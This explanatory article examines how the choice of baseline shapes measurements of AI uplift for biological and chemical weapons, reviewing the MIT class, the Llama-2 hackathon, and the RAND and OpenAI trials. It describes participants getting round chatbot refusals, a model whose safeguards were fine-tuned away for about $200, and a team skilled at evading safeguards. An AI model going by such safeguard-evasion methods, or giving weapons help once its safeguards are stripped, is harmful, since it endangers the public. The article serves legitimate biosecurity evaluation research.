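# Choosing the baseline when measuring how much AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons

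## What uplift means and why it needs a baseline

In research on AI risk, uplift is the change in a person's performance or chance of success caused by access to an AI model, relative to a stated baseline. The baseline is what the person would have without the model, which could be nothing, textbooks, a search engine, a hired expert, or an older AI model. Most of the models studied are large language models, programs that learn from text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. The worry is that such a model could guide someone with little scientific training through making a biological or chemical weapon, which has so far required specialists.

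Developers use measurements of uplift when deciding whether to release models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have each published a safety framework that ties deployment to risk thresholds. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, interpret these frameworks as mainly concerned with whether a model gives non-experts a material gain in producing and deploying a weapon. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Nearly all the evidence on this question concerns biology, and the study by Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and at Nemesys Insights, is unusual in covering all four kinds of weapon.

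### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Suppose a student spends a week on a difficult laboratory task with an AI model at hand, and succeeds. To know what the model contributed, one would have to know how the same student would have fared in the same week without it. The statistician Paul Holland set out the general form of this difficulty long before language models existed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives each person *u* two potential outcomes: Y(u, t), the result if the person receives the treatment, and Y(u, c), the result under the control condition. The effect of the treatment on that person is the difference:

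Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Nobody can observe both terms, since the student either had the model that week or did not. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He adds that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. A person without AI may still have a library card, a search engine or a knowledgeable friend, and each of these baselines gives a different value for the second term and so a different effect.

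Researchers can deal with the missing outcome in two ways. The first is to measure the same person without the treatment and then with it, assuming that nothing else has changed in between. This works badly for people, because they learn from their first attempt. The second is to estimate the average effect across a population instead of the effect on each person. The average effect equals the difference between the average outcome with the treatment and the average outcome without it, and researchers can estimate those two averages from different people. A randomised trial does this by assigning participants at random to an AI group, which has the baseline resources and the model, or a control group, which has only the baseline resources. With enough participants, the two groups should be alike in skill, diligence and prior knowledge, so a difference in their results is evidence of the model's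 effect.

An early biological example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Within each group, the researchers randomly gave half the participants only the internet and the other half the internet plus GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They justified this design by arguing that the risk from AI should be measured by how much it improves on existing resources, because the internet already holds a good deal of dangerous biological information.

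Gupta and colleagues used both of Holland's routes in a study of 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. One group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model's help on the second. Another had only the search engine and did not take part on the second day. A third had the model from the start. The researchers measured "generative uplift" by comparing people who started with the model to people who started with search, and "revisionist uplift" by comparing the first group's original and revised plans. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the revisionist figure may include the effect of an extra day's thought, a weakness that Holland's analysis would predict. The researchers partly guard against this by declaring uplift only where both comparisons show it.

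That weakness also explains some confusion over the word "baseline". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, notes that researchers use it both for a measurement of the same participants before treatment and for a control group without AI. Of the two, only a randomly assigned control group supports a claim about cause. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead calls the comparison group within a study the "control condition" and keeps "baseline" for the reference point that lets readers compare studies. The 16 practitioners interviewed for that paper described wide variation in what control groups receive. Some studies allow basic internet search, while others supply human experts or alternative software. Choosing what the control group receives is harder than in a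 trial of a drug that competes with an existing drug, because a language model does not replace any one earlier tool.

The word "uplift" is slightly awkward because it presupposes improvement. Access to a model can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse, for instance by making a beginner confident in a wrong approach, so uplift can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" for this reason. Paskov and colleagues keep the term "human uplift study" but concede that it is a misnomer.

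The average uplift in a trial may be near zero even when a few participants gain a lot, and with weapons a few capable people may be all that matters. Trials also usually count everyone who was offered the model, including those who hardly used it. That is the right figure for predicting what happens when a company gives a tool to its staff, but it may understate how much the same tool helps a motivated person who uses it for months.

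### Who takes part, and at which stage

Most misuse studies focus on novices, people with little or no practical laboratory experience, because skilled scientists already have much of what a model could offer. Studies define novices differently. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) defines them as people with little or no experience conducting complex biological experiments. Gupta and colleagues required their biology participants to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, but not a degree in the field. Someone who has taken one course can probably get more out of a textbook than someone who has taken none, so the definition of a novice affects how well the control group does.

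Laboratory, or "wet-lab", work means handling liquids, cells and instruments at a bench rather than answering questions or writing plans on a computer. It depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing or watching, which written instructions convey poorly.

A weapons effort has four broad stages: planning (choosing an aim and a method), acquisition (gathering materials and equipment), production (making the harmful agent), and delivery (releasing it against a target). Researchers divide the sequence differently. OpenAI used five stages, two of them between acquisition and release, while Gupta and colleagues added steps such as evading security measures.

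Uplift at one stage of making a weapon does not guarantee uplift for the whole effort. A model might greatly improve a written plan without improving the person's laboratory skills, in which case the effort fails at the same point as it would have without the model. OpenAI acknowledged that access to information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and its study did not test physical construction. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the notion of uplift as "not well defined" and therefore hard to measure. It proposes starting with an explicit risk model that describes the actor, motives and resources, then taking several measurements at key points in the work.

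The resources in such a description largely determine the baseline. Gupta and colleagues had participants play a lone attacker with $7,500 for three of the four kinds of weapon, and a smuggler with $75,000 for the nuclear one. An attacker with $7,500 is unlikely to employ a specialist. A state programme would employ many, so a control group restricted to a search engine would represent it poorly.

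### The difference and the ratio

When the outcome of a trial is success or failure, there are two basic ways to express uplift. The difference in success rates is the AI group's rate minus the control group's, in percentage points. The risk ratio is the AI group's rate divided by the control group's. ("Risk" is a convention from medicine, where the event is often a harm. Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical trials, says in its guidance that "probability" would be more neutral.) A difference of zero or a ratio of 1 means that the model had no effect.

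An example with invented numbers shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose 30% of people complete some task with an AI model, and comparable people would succeed 2% of the time with no resources, 10% with textbooks, 20% with internet search and 40% with a hired expert.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Success at baseline | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resources | 2% | 30% | +28 points | 15 |
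| Textbooks | 10% | 30% | +20 points | 3 |
| Internet search | 20% | 30% | +10 points | 1.5 |
| Hired expert | 40% | 30% | −10 points | 0.75 |

The AI result is the same in every row. Depending on the baseline, one person could truthfully report that the model makes success fifteen times as likely, and another that it makes success a quarter less likely, without disagreeing about the model. The baseline also affects the ratio and the difference differently. Going from no resources to textbooks cuts the ratio from 15 to 3, but the difference only falls from 28 points to 20. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, recommends giving both an absolute and a relative measure for yes-or-no outcomes like this one. The ratio has other limits, most obviously that it can't be calculated when the control group has no successes.

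The table simplifies by holding the AI result at 30% in every row. In a trial, the AI group normally gets the baseline resources too, as OpenAI's participants had the internet alongside GPT-4. People with a model and a search engine may well do better than people with only a model, so the AI result would probably differ between rows if each had its own trial.

The last row treats the model as a substitute for an expert, so it applies to someone who could have one or the other. A trial that gave both groups an expert and one of them a model as well would measure what the model adds to expert help. Its ratio could easily exceed 1 even though the model alone helps less than an expert does. A report of "uplift over experts" is hard to interpret until the reader knows which comparison the researchers made.

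A multiple such as "3x uplift" therefore gives very little information on its own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a reporting template in which researchers state the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its uncertainty, the comparison condition and the period of the study. A finding that does not fit the template usually goes beyond what the study's design can support.

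### What a model can do, what it adds, and how dangerous the world is

Much disagreement about AI and weapons comes from people answering different questions. One is what the model, or a person using it, can do. This is absolute capability, and measuring it doesn't require a control group. Another is how much the model adds, which is called uplift and depends on the baseline. A third is how dangerous the world is once the model is in it, and the answers to the first two questions don't settle that.

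Gupta and colleagues measured both a model's capability and its uplift over a search engine, and the two measures gave different results. Subject experts rated the quality of the model's instruction, and the researchers set a threshold of 10% of ratings at expert level or above. The model passed it in all four domains, with 69% for chemical, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological. Those ratings alone would have suggested uplift in every domain, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appear in both new and revised plans. That is a demanding rule with roughly 35 to 50 people in each group, so failing to meet it in the other three domains is weaker evidence against uplift than a finding of no effect would be. The results also describe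 the model before release, and the researchers report that it no longer exceeded the thresholds after Amazon added safeguards.

Estimating danger from uplift requires facts that a trial does not supply, above all how many people make an attempt. In the invented example, with internet search as the baseline, if ten people try with the model, three succeed on average, and two of the three would have succeeded anyway. If the model's availability encourages twenty people to try where ten would have tried before, six succeed on average instead of two. The number of successes triples, although the risk ratio for each attempt is still 1.5. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, for example, infers from novices' improved scores on computer-based tasks that the pool of people who could obtain enough rare knowledge to attempt harm is growing. That may well be right, but it does not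 establish how many people would act on that knowledge and then succeed in the laboratory.

Danger can also grow while measured uplift stays small. If the comparison condition improves along with the models, each new model may appear to add little. Later arguments about "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds beyond existing technology, stem from this problem. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called it a "boiling frog" problem, because the reference point shifts gradually and absolute capability can change greatly without any single study detecting it.

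## Claims of uplift made without a control group

Much of the early concern about chatbots and biological weapons drew on two exercises from 2023 in which every participant had an AI model. Researchers associated with Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), organised both. The researchers reported what people obtained with a model's help, which is Holland's Y(u, t), but had no internet-only group from which to estimate Y(u, c). Those models are long out of date, but people still claim uplift from newer ones without a control group.

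### A classroom exercise and a hackathon

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class at MIT in which people without scientific training split into three groups of three or four. ("Dual-use" research can serve both good and harmful ends.) Each group had an hour and one computer with several chatbots, including GPT-4, and asked how someone might cause a pandemic. They could also use search engines on their own devices. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, outlined how scientists obtain such viruses, and pointed to published methods that the researchers thought an expert would also have chosen. The answers omitted an important requirement for one of the four. Two groups got round occasional refusals with tricks that were easy to find online, and the third met no refusals.

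The researchers concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". But they conceded in the same paper that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and they called the work a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. Their evidence was what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risk, so they were not quite ordinary beginners.

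Later that year, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reported on a hackathon with 17 people, whose knowledge of biology ranged from none to graduate research. They had to work out whether they could obtain a historical pandemic virus for use as a weapon, and the organisers told them to be open about this pretended aim. Participants searched the web as needed and questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta had trained the original version to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the parameters can train the refusals away. The refusals had been removed from the second version, which the researchers called "Spicy". The researchers reasoned that future models with reliable safeguards would refuse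 such requests, so the original model's refusals could stand in for theirs.

The original model refused almost every openly malicious request, while the modified version nearly always tried to answer. The researchers scored the results by comparing participants' chat logs with a checklist of the key information along several routes to the virus. After one to three hours, nobody had everything needed for any route, although one person came very close. The researchers then asked the modified model the right questions themselves, and it supplied each missing item. In their own tests, it could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. Novices usually can't, and the participants lost a lot of time to false facts and invented references.

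The hackathon compared a model with safeguards to the same model without them. Someone had removed the safeguards for about $200, whereas training the original had cost an estimated $5 million. All but one of the participants found the modified version much more helpful. This comparison is informative about safeguards, but it does not show how much either version helps beyond a search engine. The researchers themselves said that online resources and scientific papers already held enough information to map several routes.

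Other accounts were less careful. The Decoder titled its article *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, but nobody in the MIT class tried to create one. The abstract of *Large Language Models and Biorisk* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, treats as established that AI assistants significantly lower the barriers to making dangerous pathogens and chemical weapons, but establishing this would require knowing how high the barriers are without an assistant. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) left open whether the models of the time taught people about dual-use topics any better than search engines did.

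### The missing premise

The reasoning from such exercises to a claim about risk usually runs like this:

1. The model gives the user correct information about making a weapon.
2. Making the weapon requires that information.
3. Therefore, access to the model raises the risk that the user will make the weapon.

The conclusion follows only if the user would not otherwise have obtained the information. If the user would have found it with a search engine in the same hour, the model made no difference to this part of the work, however accurate its answers were.

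A success rate measured only with AI sets an upper limit on uplift, but it can't show that there is any. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of participants with a model produce a workable plan. If no participants would have done so without it, uplift is 60 percentage points. If 60% would have, uplift is zero, and if 90% would have, the model lowered the success rate by 30 points. More generally, when a proportion *p* succeeds with the model, the difference in success rates must lie between *p* − 1 and *p*.

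Existing knowledge of what people can do without AI can sometimes substitute for a control group. If an untrained person made a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help, few scientists would insist on a randomised trial before worrying, because they have good reason to think untrained people almost never manage this alone. But participants in the 2023 exercises only gathered information and made plans, and nobody knew how far similar people would have got with only a search engine.

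*Propaganda or Science* (2023), a long critique by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, argues that claims of uplift need two kinds of evidence. The first is that a model provides information people can't easily get by other means (the "Principle of Substitution"). The second is that lack of information is a significant obstacle to making biological weapons (the "Blocker Principle"). The argument for uplift is weak without the second kind, because information can be necessary without being what holds people back. 1a3orn compares the case to nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, not learning the physics.

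1a3orn also traced the references in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly. A surprising number of the paper's citations on biological risk led back to the MIT class. After a handful of Google searches, 1a3orn believed that most of the alarming information from the class was very easy to find. Those searches are not a fair control either, because someone who has read about the class knows what to look for. The hackathon researchers' own tests of the modified model have the same problem, because experts chose the questions.

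### What the researchers replied

Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that users could have found the information elsewhere. They replied that models help people understand complex topics and judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." They did not claim that models provide otherwise unattainable information. This is a reasonable reply to a strict reading of the missing premise, because uplift depends on whether the user *would* have obtained the information without the model, and people fail to find or understand much that is public. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* gives a possible historical case: the chief scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose biological weapons programme failed, had a doctorate in virology but may have misunderstood a basic fact about the agent he was working with. Unlike a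 search engine, which mostly answers the questions people put to it, a chatbot may also point out something they didn't know to ask about.

1a3orn replied that one could have written the same passage about Google search when the alternative was print journals, and that few people would have outlawed search engines because of it. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the effect is small, since search engines may also have made these weapons easier to make. A trial with a control group could measure how much faster or more often people succeed with a model. It would not test the claim that people are more likely to try when the task is easier, because the organisers recruit the participants and tell them to try.

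For the hackathon, Gopal and colleagues had also trained the modified model on published virology papers, and critics asked why the model should be blamed for knowledge that came from those papers. The study's November 2023 revision added that this training had not appreciably improved the model. 1a3orn objected that the paper contained no experiment comparing the model with and without the training, so this claim also lacked a control.

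In the discussion beneath *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, where several of the hackathon researchers worked, agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increase risk. The employee wanted the hackathon repeated with a group that had no language model, and added that researchers in this field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. That is a good reason to withhold methods, but not to leave out a control group. Gopal and colleagues redacted their routes and still reported how far participants got, and they could have reported a control group's progress in the same way.

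One of the hackathon's co-authors also replied, speaking personally. The team had discussed a search-engine control before the event and decided against it. The co-author accepted that a control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that without one the paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. The co-author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that they would be useful as cheap experts because a beginner in a laboratory can usually find a textbook but needs someone to ask how to check whether an experiment has worked.

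### The case for demonstrations

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the best recent argument based on what models can do, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the US research organisation RAND. They argue that existing safety assessments underestimate the danger because the assessments assume that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge, and rely on tests that overlook how AI can help both novices and people who already have skills.

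To challenge the assumption about tacit knowledge, they examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses in 2011 without formal expertise, and past efforts to write down how scientists construct viruses. From these cases they derive "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a language model can describe in words. They then discussed producing a live virus with three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged the models' guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

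This argument is stronger than the one from the 2023 exercises because it addresses the later, practical stages. If written instructions can replace much of what people learn in the lab, then a model that writes good instructions removes a real obstacle. The argument also accounts for someone who will work for months, which a one-hour exercise can't do.

The man in the Norwegian case succeeded years before chatbots of this kind existed, so his case is also evidence of what a determined person can do with the baseline resources. The model adds less if people like him often succeed without AI, but it might help some of the others succeed if he was a rare exception among many who failed. One famous success isn't enough to determine which is true. He was also making explosives, and it is uncertain how far his experience applies to work with viruses.

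The dialogues show only that a model can give accurate guidance to people who know what to ask and can judge the answers. To measure uplift, researchers could give motivated novices a safe task requiring similar skills, let everyone use the internet, and randomly give half of them a model. If both groups failed, good instructions would not be enough, at least in the time allowed. If both succeeded, Brent and McKelvey would be right that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier, but the model's uplift would be small. Only a higher success rate in the AI group would show that the model helped. In their June 2025 preprint, Brent and McKelvey instead call for better benchmarks, while warning that it may already be too late for these to help. That urgency is the main reason to take precautions based on demonstrations before anyone has run a trial, but it does not measure uplift.

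### What the literature can support

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public evidence and found it immature, often speculative and short on methodological detail. It noted that the MIT class lacked a "critical baseline", a comparison with what people could learn from sources such as the internet. It framed the question as one of marginal risk, the subject of a framework by Kapoor, Bommasani and others. Its main comparison included four studies of language models. The MIT class was the only one without an internet comparison, and the only one listed as finding potential for uplift with no caveat about statistical significance. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not make clear whether it was statistically significant.

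The review also criticised small samples and noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies. It found no empirical work linking better access to information with success at later stages of an attack. It recommended studying the whole sequence of stages, with clear control variables and more realistic conditions.

Peppin and colleagues went further and concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase risk compared with the internet. A few small studies cannot establish this, because a non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small to detect a difference. They also quoted a US commission that reached a similar view in January 2024, reasoning that models provide no information beyond what is online. This argument also needs the unstated premise that the user would have found and understood the online material.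 The conclusion itself has since been weakened by more capable models, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports large gains for novices on computer-based work.

Developers' own tests often lack a control group as well. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, reviewed what eight AI companies had disclosed about biological tests of their models. Four had not disclosed whether they had run any. Benchmarks, which are sets of closed questions marked automatically, made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous". Models had come to outscore experts on most of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, so the results were usually ambiguous.

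The limits on uplift described earlier help explain this asymmetry. If a model can rarely do a task, it can't be the reason many people succeed at that task. If the model can usually do the task, uplift may be large or zero. A low score is reassuring only if the questions are no harder than the real work and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Even then, a person might combine the model's partial answers with other sources and do better than the model alone.

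Ho and Berg give an example of a benchmark that ignores the baseline. Its designers inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to spot them. A model that does well has demonstrated some understanding of biology, but an attacker could download the correct protocol. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test more informative because its questions concern practical problems whose answers are not meant to be available online. They still hesitate to infer uplift from it, since answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it. They did not find strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they also thought that nobody could rule it out, and they considered Anthropic largely justified in adding precautions to Claude Opus 4.

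The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes comprehensive studies of AI's effect on actual weapons development as rare, expensive, and subject to legal and ethical limits, and notes that chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones. Laboratory trials with control groups would address many of the doubts about demonstrations and benchmarks, but Ho and Berg point out that these trials can also mismeasure uplift. A trial may overestimate it if the task is too simple or if the trial supplies equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get, and may underestimate it if participants have less time and determination than an attacker would.

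## Internet search as the baseline in attack-planning studies

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study with an internet-only control group, which the 2023 exercises had lacked. All participants had internet access, and some also had a language model. Those models are long obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest, but later researchers kept the design, and people continued to cite the results as evidence that models add nothing to a search engine.

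### Why the comparison is with the internet

By late 2023, some people in the public debate were presenting alarming answers from chatbots, and others were replying that anyone could find the same material on Google. An internet-only control group could test that reply directly. RAND's report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) examines whether models can give attackers "meaningfully more useful or actionable information" than they could find online. OpenAI chose its baseline for the same reason. An executive order of October 2023 also created demand for a method, because it required companies to test their most advanced models for help with biological and nuclear weapons when there was no agreed way of doing so.

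Internet search is also a sensible minimum baseline. Almost anyone who can use a chatbot can use a search engine, so comparing chatbot users with people who have neither would count information freely available on sites like Wikipedia as help from the model. A hired expert would be a more demanding baseline, but few would-be attackers have one.

Researchers had to decide what counted as the internet. RAND's teams could use only English-language sources and had to avoid the dark web and printed material. OpenAI told its control group that anyone who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, would be disqualified. Real attackers in 2023 faced none of these rules, so both control groups had slightly fewer resources than an attacker could have had. If anything, this made it easier to find uplift from a model.

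### RAND's teams of pretend attackers

In a red-team exercise run by Mouton and colleagues, twelve teams of three researchers posed as malign groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, and each wrote a plan for a large biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labeled LLM A in the report, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not name the models, which were available in summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work for up to 80 hours.

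Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, discussed their disagreements over two days, and then scored the plans again. The main outcome, "viability", was the geometric mean of a plan's biological score *b* and its operational score *o*:

viability = √(*b* × *o*)

The geometric mean penalises plans with uneven scores, because an attack has to work on both measures. A plan scoring 3 and 3 gets a viability of 3.0, while one scoring 5 and 1 gets 2.2.

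| Resources | Teams | Biological score | Operational score | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 |

On average, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than teams with only the internet. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. When the two models were considered separately, neither group's scores differed significantly from those of the internet-only teams. The largest apparent benefit was LLM A's 0.88-point advantage in operational planning, with a p-value of 0.14. No plan in any group reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale, which begins at 7.

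The study could easily have missed a real effect. The 36 people in the main comparison produced only 12 plans, and scores varied widely, from 1.98 to 5.11 among teams with a model. Mouton and colleagues say their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. Judging by their reported statistics, this is the smallest observed difference that would have counted as significant. If a model truly raised scores by one point, the study would therefore have had only about an even chance of finding a significant result. The same statistics imply a 95% confidence interval (a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better.

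The chat logs also complicate the result, because LLM A refused many detailed questions and most of its users fell back on ordinary searching. LLM B answered more readily, but it gave information in small pieces that the teams then had to check. One team using LLM A said the model "just saves time" and offered nothing that wasn't in the literature. The trial measured how much the models helped with their safeguards on, and Mouton and colleagues note that they did not test models without safeguards.

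They offer three further explanations for the lack of a difference: the participants may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, the study's design may have limited the quality of the plans, or planning a biological attack may be very hard. The first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. To support the third, they cite a terrorism database in which only 36 of 209,706 attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon.

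### The three extra teams

RAND also recruited three teams with unusual backgrounds and had them work on the third scenario with a model. Two "crimson" teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 with LLM A and 1.25 with LLM B, compared with 3.57 for the internet-only team on the same scenario. A "black" team, skilled at getting around models' safeguards but without biological or operational experience, scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 teams.

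So none of the three teams had more biological expertise than the main teams, which generally included someone with relevant biological experience. RAND left the three out of the main comparison, and their results alone could not have shown uplift because no internet-only team had the same background. The crimson teams did badly with a model, but they might have done worse without one.

The black team's score is hard to compare with the other teams' scores because only four experts scored its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that lowered other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking half a point off would leave the black team at about 4.7, behind the best of the main teams. RAND added the team partway through, after seeing others struggle to get useful answers from the models. Mouton and colleagues credit its success mainly to careful reading of scientific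 papers, and found that the model and the team's skill at evading safeguards contributed little. They conclude that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. That is plausible, and it is also why comparing twelve teams could not reveal much about the models.

### OpenAI's larger trial of individuals

OpenAI's trial avoided some of these problems by testing its 50 biologists and 50 students individually. Each completed five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a threat to releasing it. They had up to five hours and typically took about three. Biosecurity specialists from the contractor Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. They gave each answer a score from 1 to 10 for accuracy, which meant including the key steps, and another for completeness, which meant including the details needed to carry them out.

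The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than those with only the internet. For the students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 did not save either group time or make the tasks seem easier, and answers were rarely innovative with or without it. OpenAI cautions that the difference in completeness may partly reflect the length of model-written answers, since people using a search engine do not always write down every detail they find.

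The students gained less than the experts, but the two groups used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. The students had also used language models far more often before the trial. Their smaller gain could come from knowing less biology, from the refusals, or from chance.

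OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy", and that the uplift was too small to be conclusive. But the researchers thought the unrestricted version might help experts get information about biological threats. They suggested that their use of this version, their larger sample and their different tasks could explain why their conclusion differed from RAND's.

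None of the differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's strict standard. The researchers ran a separate test for each outcome, task and group of participants. Running many tests makes false positives likely, because at the usual 5% threshold, twenty tests of a useless treatment will produce one positive result on average. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Correcting for all 50 combinations of five outcomes, five tasks and two groups would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.1%. With only 25 people in each condition, only a very large effect could be significant. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

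### Marcus's objection

The psychologist Gary Marcus, professor emeritus at New York University, drew attention to that footnote. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible relationships without a clear hypothesis. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with a single test of total accuracy. He wrote that OpenAI had understated a result that ought to count as significant by correcting for dozens of comparisons. He suspected that it did so out of inexperience rather than on purpose.

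Marcus is right that the correction made it much harder to show that the model helps at all, though testing each task separately makes sense for finding out where it helps. The uncorrected result isn't decisive either. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement and make significance easier to reach. The published study also doesn't list total accuracy as an outcome chosen in advance, and Marcus himself called for a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test.

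Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He compared the fact that biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks to five coin tosses landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. He also observed that 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a score of 8 on one task, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and suggested that experts might be four times as likely to succeed with a model. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 were going to reach that score anyway, a random split would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus also picked this task out of five, and corrections for multiple tests are meant to guard against that kind of selection.

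OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Marcus, but its paper had already made the related point that standard statistical methods are designed mainly to prevent false positives, whereas in a safety test a false negative may be much more harmful. If OpenAI believed this, leading with the corrected result was an odd choice. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, raised a separate problem with the scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who found nearly everything could score about the same as someone who found nothing. The rule exists because a real attempt would fail at the missed step, but the scores may therefore miss gains in knowledge.

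### What a null result can show

Meta used the same comparison for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes pairs of participants planning attacks in six-hour scenarios, with an internet-only control group. Meta found no significant uplift and judged the risk from release to be low. As with RAND's study, how reassuring the result is depends on how many teams took part and how much their scores varied.

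A small study can miss a real effect, so researchers who want to show that a model adds nothing important need to decide beforehand how much uplift would matter, then show that the plausible range of effects lies below that amount. RAND's results make an average gain of two points very unlikely, but they do not rule out a gain of half a point. Nobody had established whether half a point would matter, and OpenAI named this as one of the main gaps in the field. Gupta and colleagues later set the smallest uplift that would matter at a tenth of the scoring range. On OpenAI's scale that would be 0.9 points, slightly more than the 0.88-point gain in accuracy among the biologists in OpenAI's study.

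An unchanged average can also hide the few large gains that matter most with weapons. Suppose a model raises the plans of two people in ten from 3 to 7 on RAND's scale, and lowers the other eight people's scores by a point each because they waste time on its mistakes. The average doesn't change, but two people now have satisfactory plans where nobody did before. LLM B may have lowered some scores in a similar way, since some teams found it slow and unreliable.

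How much the internet helps depends on who is using it. OpenAI's participants found step-by-step methods for dangerous work more easily than the researchers had expected, but all of them had taken at least one university-level biology course. Complete beginners would probably get less out of a search engine and might gain more from a model. Neither study took people with no background in biology and compared those who had a model with those who had only the internet.

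These studies did provide good evidence that alarming output from a chatbot does not by itself prove added danger. Mouton and colleagues found such output in their logs, including discussions of how to cause mass casualties. When they checked the worst examples, they found similar material on public health websites, in journals or elsewhere online. They also saw no model output that gave its users a meaningful advantage over the internet-only teams. This evidence covers only the planning stage, and only skilled researchers using two restricted models from 2023. Laboratory trials are needed to test whether a model helps people carry out the work.

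### From "no significant difference" to "no uplift"

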